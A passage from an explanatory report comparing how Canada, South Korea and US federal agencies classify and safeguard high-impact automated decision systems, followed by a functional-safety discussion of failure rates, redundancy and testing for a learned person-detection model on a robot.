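| Equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy | High (3) | Moderate (2) | Agency's judgement |
| Health and well-being | High (3) | Little to none (1) | Agency's judgement |
| Economic interests | Very high (4) | Moderate (2) | Judgement, though the size of the penalty is a fact |
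| Environment | Little to none (1) | Little to none (1) | Agency's judgement |
| Reversibility | Difficult to reverse (3) | Likely reversible (2) | Judgement before launch; later, time and cost of reversal |
| Duration | Years (3) | Months (2) | Judgement before launch; later, a fact |
| Effect of wrongly including or missing someone | Very high (4) | Moderate (2) | Agency's judgement |
| **Total** | **24** | **14** | |

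Officials could give the optimistic answers honestly. If they believe that the software is accurate and that anyone it wrongly accuses will appeal, they could reasonably describe the effects as moderate and likely reversible. But those are the beliefs the assessment ought to examine.

Most of the other answers are facts that an outsider with access to the system could check. These answers are the same for both versions of the agency.

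| Area | Features of the system | Assumed points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Frequent litigation; disadvantaged claimants; a target for fraudsters | 14 of 22 |
| System | Outside companies built and configured it; no manual process ready to take over | 11 of 17 |
| Algorithm | Secret and hard to explain, but with fixed rules and no learning during use | 7 of 15 |
| Decision | Affects economic interests and social assistance | 2 of 8 |
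| Rest of impact | Full automation; judges intent; changes staff roles; no tests across groups of claimants | 16 of 20 |
| Data | Personal information from several sources; links to other IT systems | 30 of 55 |
| **Total** | | **80 of 137** |

Adding 80 to each total from the first table gives raw scores of 104 and 94. The level then depends on whether the agency reaches 62 points on mitigation:

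| | Mitigation of 61 or less | Mitigation of 62 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in hindsight | 104 points, 62%: Level III | 88.4 points, 52%: Level III |
| Optimistic answers | 94 points, 56%: Level III | 79.9 points, 47%: Level II |

Neither optimistic answers nor good mitigation alone lowers the level, but together they bring the system down to Level II, where software may find people guilty of fraud without a human decision. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the answers in the second table totalled 75 points instead of 80, good mitigation would lower even the hindsight version to Level II.

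An agency like Michigan's probably could not have reached 62 points with accurate answers at launch if it had not consulted claimants, tested for bias or set up effective monitoring. But several mitigation questions are easy to answer favourably. An agency gets credit for having a recourse process, and Michigan had one, since claimants could appeal. The answer doesn't show how many people saw the notice in time. Whether the software logs its decisions can be checked, but a complete log would earn the same credit whether the accusations in it were true or false. Other answers, such as whether processes exist to ensure "impartiality and ethical conduct", depend on the agency's opinion of itself.

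A department can earn points for plans at the design stage, because many of the questions are about what it *will* do. Before launch, it must answer again based on what it has done, and that second result is the one it publishes. But by then it has already built the system and may have reduced its staff.

### Should safeguards lower the class?

The main argument for a deduction is that it gives managers a reason to pay for safeguards early. Without one, the score would also treat otherwise similar systems with very different safeguards as equally risky. Canada's deduction is modest, and testing, monitoring and recourse remain compulsory at every level. A department also has to complete a new assessment with updated information to get a lower level, even if it has carried out all the duties its current level imposes.

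However, a lower level can remove the check on whether the safeguards work. A system with a raw score of 47 points, or 28%, is at Level II, and at least one outside expert must review it. If the department reports safeguards strong enough to earn 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 40 points, or 24%. The system is then at Level I, which requires no peer review of those safeguards.

The safeguards that earn the deduction also don't match the duty it removes. A department can collect points for de-identifying personal data, documenting how it fixed data errors and recording which version of the software made each decision. These are good practices, but none of them would stop a program from treating an honest claimant as a fraudster. Yet when the deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II, it removes the requirement that a human make the decision. Engineers would normally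 have to show that a safeguard works against the failure in question before getting credit for it.

For duties that verify a system or protect people from its errors, the objection seems stronger than the defence. Canada could keep the incentive by basing peer review and human decisions on the raw score, and letting mitigation reduce only less important requirements, such as the seniority of the approving official. It could also give credit only for safeguards that somebody outside the project has tested. This would cost more, particularly for small systems, and departments might answer the risk questions more optimistically to compensate.

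That last problem already exists, because departments score themselves. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares algorithmic impact assessments with those for the environment, privacy and human rights, warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". It argues that an assessment should let people measure and contest the harm they experience, and identify who is responsible for remedying it. Michigan's claimants had to do much of that through the courts.

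### How departments answer in practice

No systematic audit appears to have compared departments' answers with how their systems behave, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing from Canada's immigration department, lists seven systems with published assessments, all at Level II. They include tools that sort visa applications, help process privately sponsored refugees and look for fraud. The scores may be accurate, since several of the tools only sort applications or approve simple ones. But Level II is also the highest level at which a department can let software decide alone, and readers cannot tell from the results whether the scoring was careful or merely convenient.

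Like MiDAS, one of the seven, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, searches for signs of fraud, but according to IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*, it neither makes nor recommends decisions. Risk assessment officers receive its results and verify them independently. The officers who decide applications see only those officers' findings, not the tool's output. If the tool flags an honest applicant, a risk assessment officer has a chance to clear them before the decision. The tool's design provides this protection, which Level II would not have required.

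A machine-learning system for Canada's employment insurance is a closer parallel in subject matter. An older version of the questionnaire placed it at Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction. The system therefore needed no peer review. The answers are published, but readers outside the department have little means of checking them.

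Peer review provides some verification at the higher levels. When the immigration department (IRCC) built a model to assess certain work permit applications, data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry reviewed it. One of their aims, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, was to validate the department's own impact assessment. The reviewers were independent of the project but worked for the same government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also allows academics, civil society researchers and outside companies to act as reviewers, and recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

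Scores are hard to compare over time because the questionnaire keeps changing. It had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in late 2024, and now has 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the scoring method has also changed, and that the team in charge calls it a work in progress.

A more basic gap is that the directive sets no standard for meeting its duties. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people who had to implement it wanted to know what standard they should meet, but that this standard "wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca).

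For a fraud system, such a standard could be fairly simple. Before launch and every month afterwards, investigators who cannot see the software's conclusions would decide 100 randomly chosen cases in which it had found fraud. If they disagreed with more than five of its findings, the agency would have to suspend automatic findings. At the error rate of MiDAS's automatic findings, they would have disagreed with about 85 of the first 100. The limit of five is a policy choice and not obviously generous to claimants, since a 5% error rate over 40,000 findings would still mean 2,000 false accusations.

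## High-impact AI in South Korea and in US federal agencies

South Korea and the US federal government class an AI system as high-impact largely according to how far its output determines a decision about a person. This gives automation much more weight than it has in Canada's questionnaire, where full automation is one risk among many.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers businesses that develop AI or use it to provide products and services, including foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. In the US, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.

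### South Korea's two steps

The first step in deciding whether an AI system is high-impact in South Korea is to check a list of sectors. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* says the ministry's guideline covers energy, drinking water, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and medical devices, biometrics in criminal investigations, recruitment, loans, public services and schools. CSET's translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), shows that the public services entry includes decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for a service and what they must pay for it. The government can add areas by presidential decree.

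Under the ministry's guidelines, a company whose AI system is in an area listed in the Act must also assess whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The Act read alone seems to make every system in a listed area high-impact. *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen, 2026) describes this second step in detail. Each sector has its own criteria and examples. For decisions about individuals, the factors include whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision makes a major change to someone's rights, and whether the person could recover from the harm. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* also advises companies to record how often harm may occur.

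In most sectors, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality or the decision relies substantively on the output. Medical devices are an exception because their status follows a separate classification in Korea's law on digital medical products.

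This differs from the EU AI Act, where having a human decision-maker does not by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. The Korean approach makes some sense, because a loan officer who really decides each case will catch many of the software's mistakes. But the quality of a review depends on workload and habit, and a company has to document its assessment before deployment, when nobody has yet reviewed a real case. In Michigan, staff involvement did not prevent thousands of false fraud findings. A Korean system could also become high-impact without any change to the software if the company doubled each reviewer's caseload.

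A company that is unsure can ask the ministry for a ruling under Article 33, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. The ruling is only administrative guidance, so a court could disagree with it. The guidelines are not binding either. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry published them on the day the Act took effect and revised them a week later.

### The Korean duties and their enforcement

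A high-impact system brings five main duties: a risk management plan, a plan for explaining outputs, measures to protect users, human supervision and documentation. Eichen sets out how the guidelines divide them between the developer and the company that uses the AI to provide a service. Several concern what happens after an error:

| Factor | Developer | Company providing the service |
|---|---|---|
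| Error detection | Build error detection into the system, and make its outputs storable and analysable | Collect complaints and error reports, and pass them to the developer |
| Capability control on error | Build an emergency stop, and set criteria for when a person should intervene | Keep the ability to pause, restart or disable the system |
| Remediation | Use the feedback to update the system | Set up incident response, and procedures for redress and compensation |

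Eichen lists no duty to provide a back-up and no performance figures. A developer must build an emergency stop, but a stop that takes a minute to work might satisfy that duty just as well as one that takes a tenth of a second.

The company providing the service can adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection if it has not materially modified the system, but it is still responsible for its own human oversight and records. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as a developer and takes on both sets of duties.

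Companies must only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, which is a weaker obligation (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). They still have a commercial reason to do it, because public bodies that want to use a high-impact product must give priority to those that have been assessed, according to *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), the Korean guideline on these assessments.

Enforcement has been deliberately light. The ministry can demand data, inspect companies and order corrections, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). But according to the US government's International Trade Administration, the ministry is generally deferring both investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. A company that wrongly classifies its system in 2026 is therefore unlikely to be investigated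 or fined unless such harm occurs.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an analysis of the draft decree, called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Civil society groups made similar complaints before the Act took effect. A 2025 APC report lists the narrow scope of the high-impact rules, low penalties and weak remedies for affected people among the main points of dispute. The grace period is easier to defend than the size of the fine. Companies received the final guidelines only on the day the law took effect, so immediate fines would have punished some of them for misreading rules they had just seen. But a large company could treat a $20,000 fine as a minor cost even after the grace period.

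### The US "principal basis" test

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to services such as housing, credit and government benefits, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. A footnote adds that AI used in such a decision is not high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for it.

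The memorandum doesn't define "principal basis" or give agencies a way to measure it. The wording "*a* principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one. If an officer gives equal weight to a risk score and a bank record, both could qualify. An agency that reads the phrase as "*the* principal basis" would exclude the score.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include traffic control, robots that could injure people, medical diagnosis, crime forecasts, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. One category covers determining eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud against government services and adjudicating penalties. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

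This presumption applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, so an agency must still decide for itself whether a system meets that condition, which is the hardest part of the test.

Another gap is that the definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If Michigan's fraud system worked entirely by such rules, the memorandum would not cover a federal copy of it, however many people it accused, but Canada's directive would.

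### What US agencies must do

OMB requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Besides training operators and collecting feedback from users and the public, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, if necessary by sending it queries and observing the answers;
- complete an impact assessment, which somebody in the agency who did not work on the system reviews, and which the official accepting the risk signs;
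- monitor the system for adverse effects and for changes in its context, "where feasible";
- provide human oversight, and a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices";
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

The qualifying words allow for cases such as OMB's example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately and could not prevent harm if it had to wait for human approval. But they also make it hard to check whether an agency has met its duties. An inspector who finds no fail-safe must show that one was practicable before concluding that the agency broke the rule.

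Agencies report their compliance in an annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes multiple-choice questions on whether a system has an appropriate fail-safe and whether an appeal process exists. Agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact systems. The questions don't cover what triggers the fail-safe, whether anybody has tried it, or how many appeals succeed.

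The practices have two exceptions for systems that still count as high-impact. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year.

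### What the inventories show

In the 2025 inventory, 41 agencies reported just over 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The share was 16.5% in 2024, when the Biden administration's broader test covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

Agencies apply the high-impact label unevenly. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave it to 215 of its 367 uses, including a call-centre voicebot (Government Executive, 2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services gave it to 2 of 447, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data. Some of the variation reflects differences in the agencies' work. NASA classed only one of its 425 uses as high-impact, and most of the others are research. Such differences explain less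 well why the Department of Health and Human Services labelled so few.

Another 110 uses fall in a listed category, but the agencies decided they were not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

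Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. This seems right, but that test could cover too many systems. A search tool that finds the relevant regulation is also part of the process, and if every such tool needed an impact assessment, reviewers would have less time for the systems used to accuse people of fraud.

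The safeguards are often missing from the record. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. The tally gives these figures for all 445:

| Practice | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
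| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

A blank doesn't mean that a safeguard is absent. Many of these systems were not yet deployed, so their agencies did not have to answer, and some agencies have since updated their own inventories. Of the 128 systems with an answer on appeals, only 16 had an established process.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had responded. Veterans Affairs had filled in the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department listed no information about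 appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies changed how they classified their systems. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. These changes may well be corrections, since office assistants and records systems are seldom used to make decisions about people. But relabelling a system takes less work than testing it and doesn't require approval from anyone outside the agency.

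The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs. Neither had posted updates when FedScoop published its findings. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

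Delays also occurred under the previous rules. By mid-December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them had received extensions of up to a year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

### One benefits system under both tests

Suppose a company supplies a housing-benefit agency with a machine-learning system that reads 10,000 claims a month. It recommends paying 9,700 immediately and sending an inspector to investigate the other 300. If 60 of those 300 claims are fraudulent, 240 honest households will have to prove they are entitled to the money.

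Both governments list this kind of use. After that, the result depends on how the office works:

| How the agency uses the output | South Korea | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| It pays the 9,700 claims without review | Probably not high-impact: an overpayment is usually recoverable | Probably high-impact: the output alone decides who gets paid |
| An inspector investigates each flagged claim for a day and makes the final decision | Generally not high-impact | Unclear: the score decides who faces an inspection, but the inspector's evidence decides who loses the benefit |
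| An inspector refuses flagged claims after two minutes with the score | Probably high-impact | High-impact |
| An inspector weighs the score equally with a bank record and a landlord's statement | Probably high-impact if the refusal relies substantively on the score | High-impact if a decision can have several principal bases, otherwise not |

The first row differs because the Korean factors concern harm, while the US definition refers to any significant effect, good or bad, on access to benefits.

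In the second row, the US answer depends on which decision the agency examines. The decision to inspect rests almost entirely on the software's score, and an inspection that involves bank statements and a home visit significantly affects privacy. If the agency examines that decision, the system is high-impact, even if every inspector is excellent. An agency that considers only the final refusal would conclude that the system is not high-impact.

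The Korean answer is clearer, but it means that a system with good inspectors is not classed as high-impact, so the high-impact duties on error detection and redress do not apply. The inspectors may clear all 240 honest households, but the Act's high-impact rules would not require anyone to find out why the software keeps flagging them.

The agency could settle much of this with an experiment in which one group of inspectors gets 200 files with a low risk score attached and another group gets the same files with a high score. If the first group refused 20 claims and the second refused 130, the score would account for 110 of the 130 refusals. It would then be hard to deny that the score was a principal basis for the refusals, or to call the review substantive. M-25-21 sets no figure for such a test, and Eichen mentions none in the Korean guidelines.

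This system would also need a defined fail-safe. A better safe state than switching the software off would be to keep paying each existing claimant until an inspector has decided, because switching it off does not help a family whose payment has already stopped. An auditor could check the payment records to confirm that payments continued.

Colorado's law on automated decisions, signed on 14 May 2026, sets a lower threshold than "principal basis". It applies to technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). These include decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) explains that the law replaces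 a 2024 act on "high-risk" AI, which never took effect, and requires notices, record-keeping and human review instead of that act's broad governance duties. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

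### NIST's plans for critical infrastructure

AI that runs a pump or a power station may make no decision about a person, so its risk depends more on how the equipment behaves when the AI fails than on how much the AI influences a decision. In April 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced guidance on this, a "profile" that will apply its existing AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure.

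*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the project's two-page outline, lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. Graceful degradation means that a system loses some functions when something goes wrong but keeps the most important ones. Fail-safe operation means that a system is left in a safe state when it fails. For example, if an AI that schedules a city's water pumps lost the pressure readings from one district, it could degrade gracefully by running that district's pumps on a fixed timetable while it continued to optimise the rest. If it lost every reading, a fail-safe design might hand all the pumps to a simple controller that keeps the pressure within safe limits.

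The note gives similar examples, including an optimisation system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" and alerts human supervisors. Another is a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which always responds to the same input in the same way. These examples are closer to engineering than anything in M-25-21, where "fail-safe" could mean almost any precaution.

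NIST promises "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" in the note, but the note doesn't yet contain any measures, such as how much function a degraded system must keep, how quickly it must alert somebody, or which failures it must survive. As of June 2026, NIST had not published a draft profile. Its *Concept Note* page offered only the outline and an invitation to join a group that will comment on the work. For now, a water company that wants a pass mark for its pumps will have to set its own.

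## A robot that must stop for people: how engineers test back-up and error detection

Makers of industrial machines already have pass marks for back-up and error detection. These come from functional safety, the engineering of systems that prevent accidents by acting correctly when needed. Its general standard, IEC 61508, limits how often a protective system may fail dangerously. Machine makers usually use one of two narrower standards, IEC 62061 or ISO 13849.

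A robot arm moves car doors in a cell that workers sometimes enter to clear a jam. A camera watches the floor, a learned model checks the picture for people, and a controller cuts power to the arm if the model detects anyone. The safety function is this whole chain, from the camera to the switches that cut the power. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the arm moving when somebody is inside the cell. A needless stop interrupts production but counts as a safe failure.

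### From an injury to a failure rate

*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of Norwegian university lecture notes, describes how engineers use IEC 62061 to set a safety target based on risk. They rate the worst injury from 1 (first aid) to 4 (death, or the loss of an eye or arm). They then rate how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is and whether a person could avoid the harm, and add these three ratings. The severity rating and the sum together determine the target, which is called the safety integrity level (SIL).

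The robot has a severity rating of 4. Workers enter several times a day for a few minutes (rated 4), a dangerous movement is possible (3), and people could only rarely get out of the way (3). These three ratings add up to 10, which at this severity requires SIL 2. If the arm is so fast that nobody could avoid it, the last rating rises to 5 and the sum to 12, which requires SIL 3.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Equivalent for one machine running non-stop |
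|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1,140 years |

IEC 61508 has a fourth safety integrity level (SIL 4), but IEC 62061 does not use it. Lundteigen suggests this is because people work too closely with machines for human error to be rare enough for that level. ISO 13849 uses five performance levels, from a to e, and level d covers the same failure rates as SIL 2.

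The judgement about whether a worker could get clear therefore changes the target tenfold, but it gives the engineers a number to meet. If workers enter the cell 20 times a day, a million hours include about 830,000 entries, so SIL 2 would allow roughly one missed person in 830,000. This conversion is approximate because the standard counts failures of the function per hour, not individual misses.

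### Two other ratings that include failure handling

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar factor called controllability, which is how hard it would be for drivers or others to avoid the harm (rated up to 3). Engineers also rate the hazard's severity (up to 3) and exposure to the driving situation (up to 4). A total of 10 gives the strictest level, ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

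A fault that could kill people in a common driving situation gets level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could keep control, and level B if at least 99% could. A manufacturer can test this by triggering the fault on a closed track and counting the drivers who keep control, but the result holds only for drivers as alert as those in the test.

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part can fail. Traditionally, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three ratings. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice. If the robot's model misses a kneeling worker, the ratings might be 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which gives 180. A frozen camera image might score 10, 4 and 2, which gives 80. Its detection rating is low because a simple check can reveal the failure.

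Multiplying the ratings can hide important differences. A leaking gearbox with ratings of 4, 9 and 5 also scores 180, although it is unlikely to kill anybody. The ratings are ranks, so a failure with an occurrence rating of 4 is not necessarily twice as frequent as one rated 2. For this reason, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table of priorities.

The term "detection" can also be misleading, because in the analysis of a design it usually refers to whether tests will reveal a weakness before the product goes on sale. A team could therefore earn a good rating for thorough laboratory tests even if the robot has no way of detecting an error while it runs. The 2019 handbook added a separate analysis that rates monitoring during operation.

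### Credit for error detection

In functional safety, diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a system's own checks detect. Suppose the camera and its electronics fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the checks detect 90% of those failures, an undetected one occurs once in a million hours. ISO 13849 classes coverage below 60% as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

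Engineers count a failure as detected only if the machine then reaches a safe state, usually by stopping; lighting a warning lamp is not enough. This rule combines error detection with capability control on error, two duties that the laws in earlier sections tend to list separately.

Testers can measure coverage by creating faults. They might unplug the camera 100 times, freeze its image 100 times and corrupt its memory 100 times, then count how often the robot stops. The result depends on which faults they think of and how common each one is in practice. Testers also learn little about the model this way. If the camera delivers a clear picture of a kneeling worker and the model classifies the worker as a pallet, all the equipment is working, so none of these checks will stop the arm.

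### Two channels with a shared weakness

A channel is a set of parts that can perform the whole safety function alone. A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. Suppose the robot has two channels, either of which can stop it, and each misses a person once in 1,000 demands. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million.

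Now suppose that a fraction β (beta) of each channel's misses come from causes that affect both, such as glare or a dip in the power supply. If *p* is the miss rate of one channel, there are two ways for both to fail:

- A shared cause makes both miss, with probability β*p*.
- Each misses for its own reasons. One channel does so with probability (1 − β)*p*, so both do with probability ((1 − β)*p*)².

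Adding these gives a very close approximation:

*P*(both miss) = ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the independent part is 0.0009², or 0.00000081, and the shared part is 0.0001. The total is about 0.0001008, or 1 in 9,900. A shared cause behind a tenth of the misses makes joint failure about 100 times more frequent than it would be if all misses were independent.

| Misses with a shared cause | Both channels miss about once in |
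|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 |
| 50% | 2,000 |

A third channel with the same shared weakness would barely help, because it could only reduce the independent part.

The standard's formula for failures per hour also has an independent part and a shared part. Lundteigen applies it to a circular saw with two switches that cut the power. Each switch has an undetected dangerous failure once in 2 million hours, and β, the share of these failures that affect both switches, is 10%. The pair fails about once in 19 million hours. If all failures were independent and the switches were inspected yearly, the pair would fail about once in 460 million hours. Adding the second switch still cuts the failure rate roughly tenfold, and together with the door sensor the design meets SIL 2.

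Engineers take β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, from handbooks, manufacturers' documents or a checklist. The formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) use one value for failures that diagnostics detect and another for those they miss. According to the publisher's summary (IEC, 2010), the method in part 6 of IEC 61508 quantifies "hardware-related" common causes. It can account for heat or a shared power supply, but it was not designed to estimate how often two models make the same mistake because they were trained on similar photographs.

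### How many trials are enough

If a system's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a limit with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The number of trials needed is therefore close to 3/*p*, which explains the rule of thumb for the emergency-call test. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials, and a limit of 1 in a million requires just under 3 million. At 20 seconds per trial, the smaller test lasts about 17 hours and the larger one almost two years without a break. A single miss would raise the smaller test to about 4,700 trials.

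Engineers can multiply the two channels' miss-rate limits, each from 3,000 tests, to get 1 in a million only if the channels miss independently. The same trials are too few to check this. If both channels miss together once in 10,000 demands, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials will not reveal a single joint miss.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, even when it has back-up versions. They also argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the low failure rates required.

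Factories can collect more data than laboratories. If 411 identical robots each have 20 entries a day, they reach 3 million in a year. Most misses would injure nobody, so somebody would still have to check whether the system missed anyone. A software update that changes the model also makes the earlier entries weaker evidence about the new version.

### Why learned models strain the method

The usual calculations suit parts that fail at random. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which describes a technical report on calculating failure rates, lists constant failure rates among the report's basic assumptions. That assumption is reasonable for a switch during its useful life. But a trained model does not wear out, and if it mistakes a particular image of a kneeling worker for a pallet, it will normally do so every time, in every robot that runs the same software.

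Models tend to repeat their mistakes even when their output varies from run to run. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested how well models that process images and text follow paths through pictures. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Showing a robot the same 100 scenes 30 times each therefore provides far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

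Engineers call design mistakes systematic faults, to distinguish them from random faults. To prevent them in software, IEC 62061 calls for written requirements, modular design, testing and control of changes. These steps still help with a learned model, but nobody can write down every way a person might look from above, and a reviewer cannot find the rule for "person" by reading the model's weights.

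Testers also can't check every possible input, so they have to choose a sample. They can check both positions of a door switch, open and closed. But a picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

The test trials must resemble actual use. Suppose people kneel or crouch in 1% of entries and the model misses 5% of them. These cases alone cause one miss in 2,000 entries, which is half the rate allowed by a 1-in-1,000 limit but about 400 times the rate allowed by SIL 2. Even a million successful trials will not reveal the problem if the testers always walk in upright. A better plan would set a separate limit on misses of people who are kneeling or crouching, and run enough of those trials to show that the model meets it.

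### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming is a traditional defence against design mistakes in which separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the majority result. It works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

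Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

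Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and in some cases eight failed together. If eight particular programs each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, all eight would fail together once in 10²⁴ cases.

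This probably happened because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Using separate teams does not remove this kind of common cause, because the difficulty is in the task itself.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Critics can fairly object that most of the programmers were students with little work experience, and that versions can be useful without being independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton that found worthwhile gains despite shared failures. This agrees with the formula above, in which a second channel with a β of 10% still cuts misses about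 tenfold.

A second version of the program can also be used to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A robot can likewise stop when its two versions differ, because stopping puts it in a safe state. Neither system detects the error when both versions make the same mistake.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

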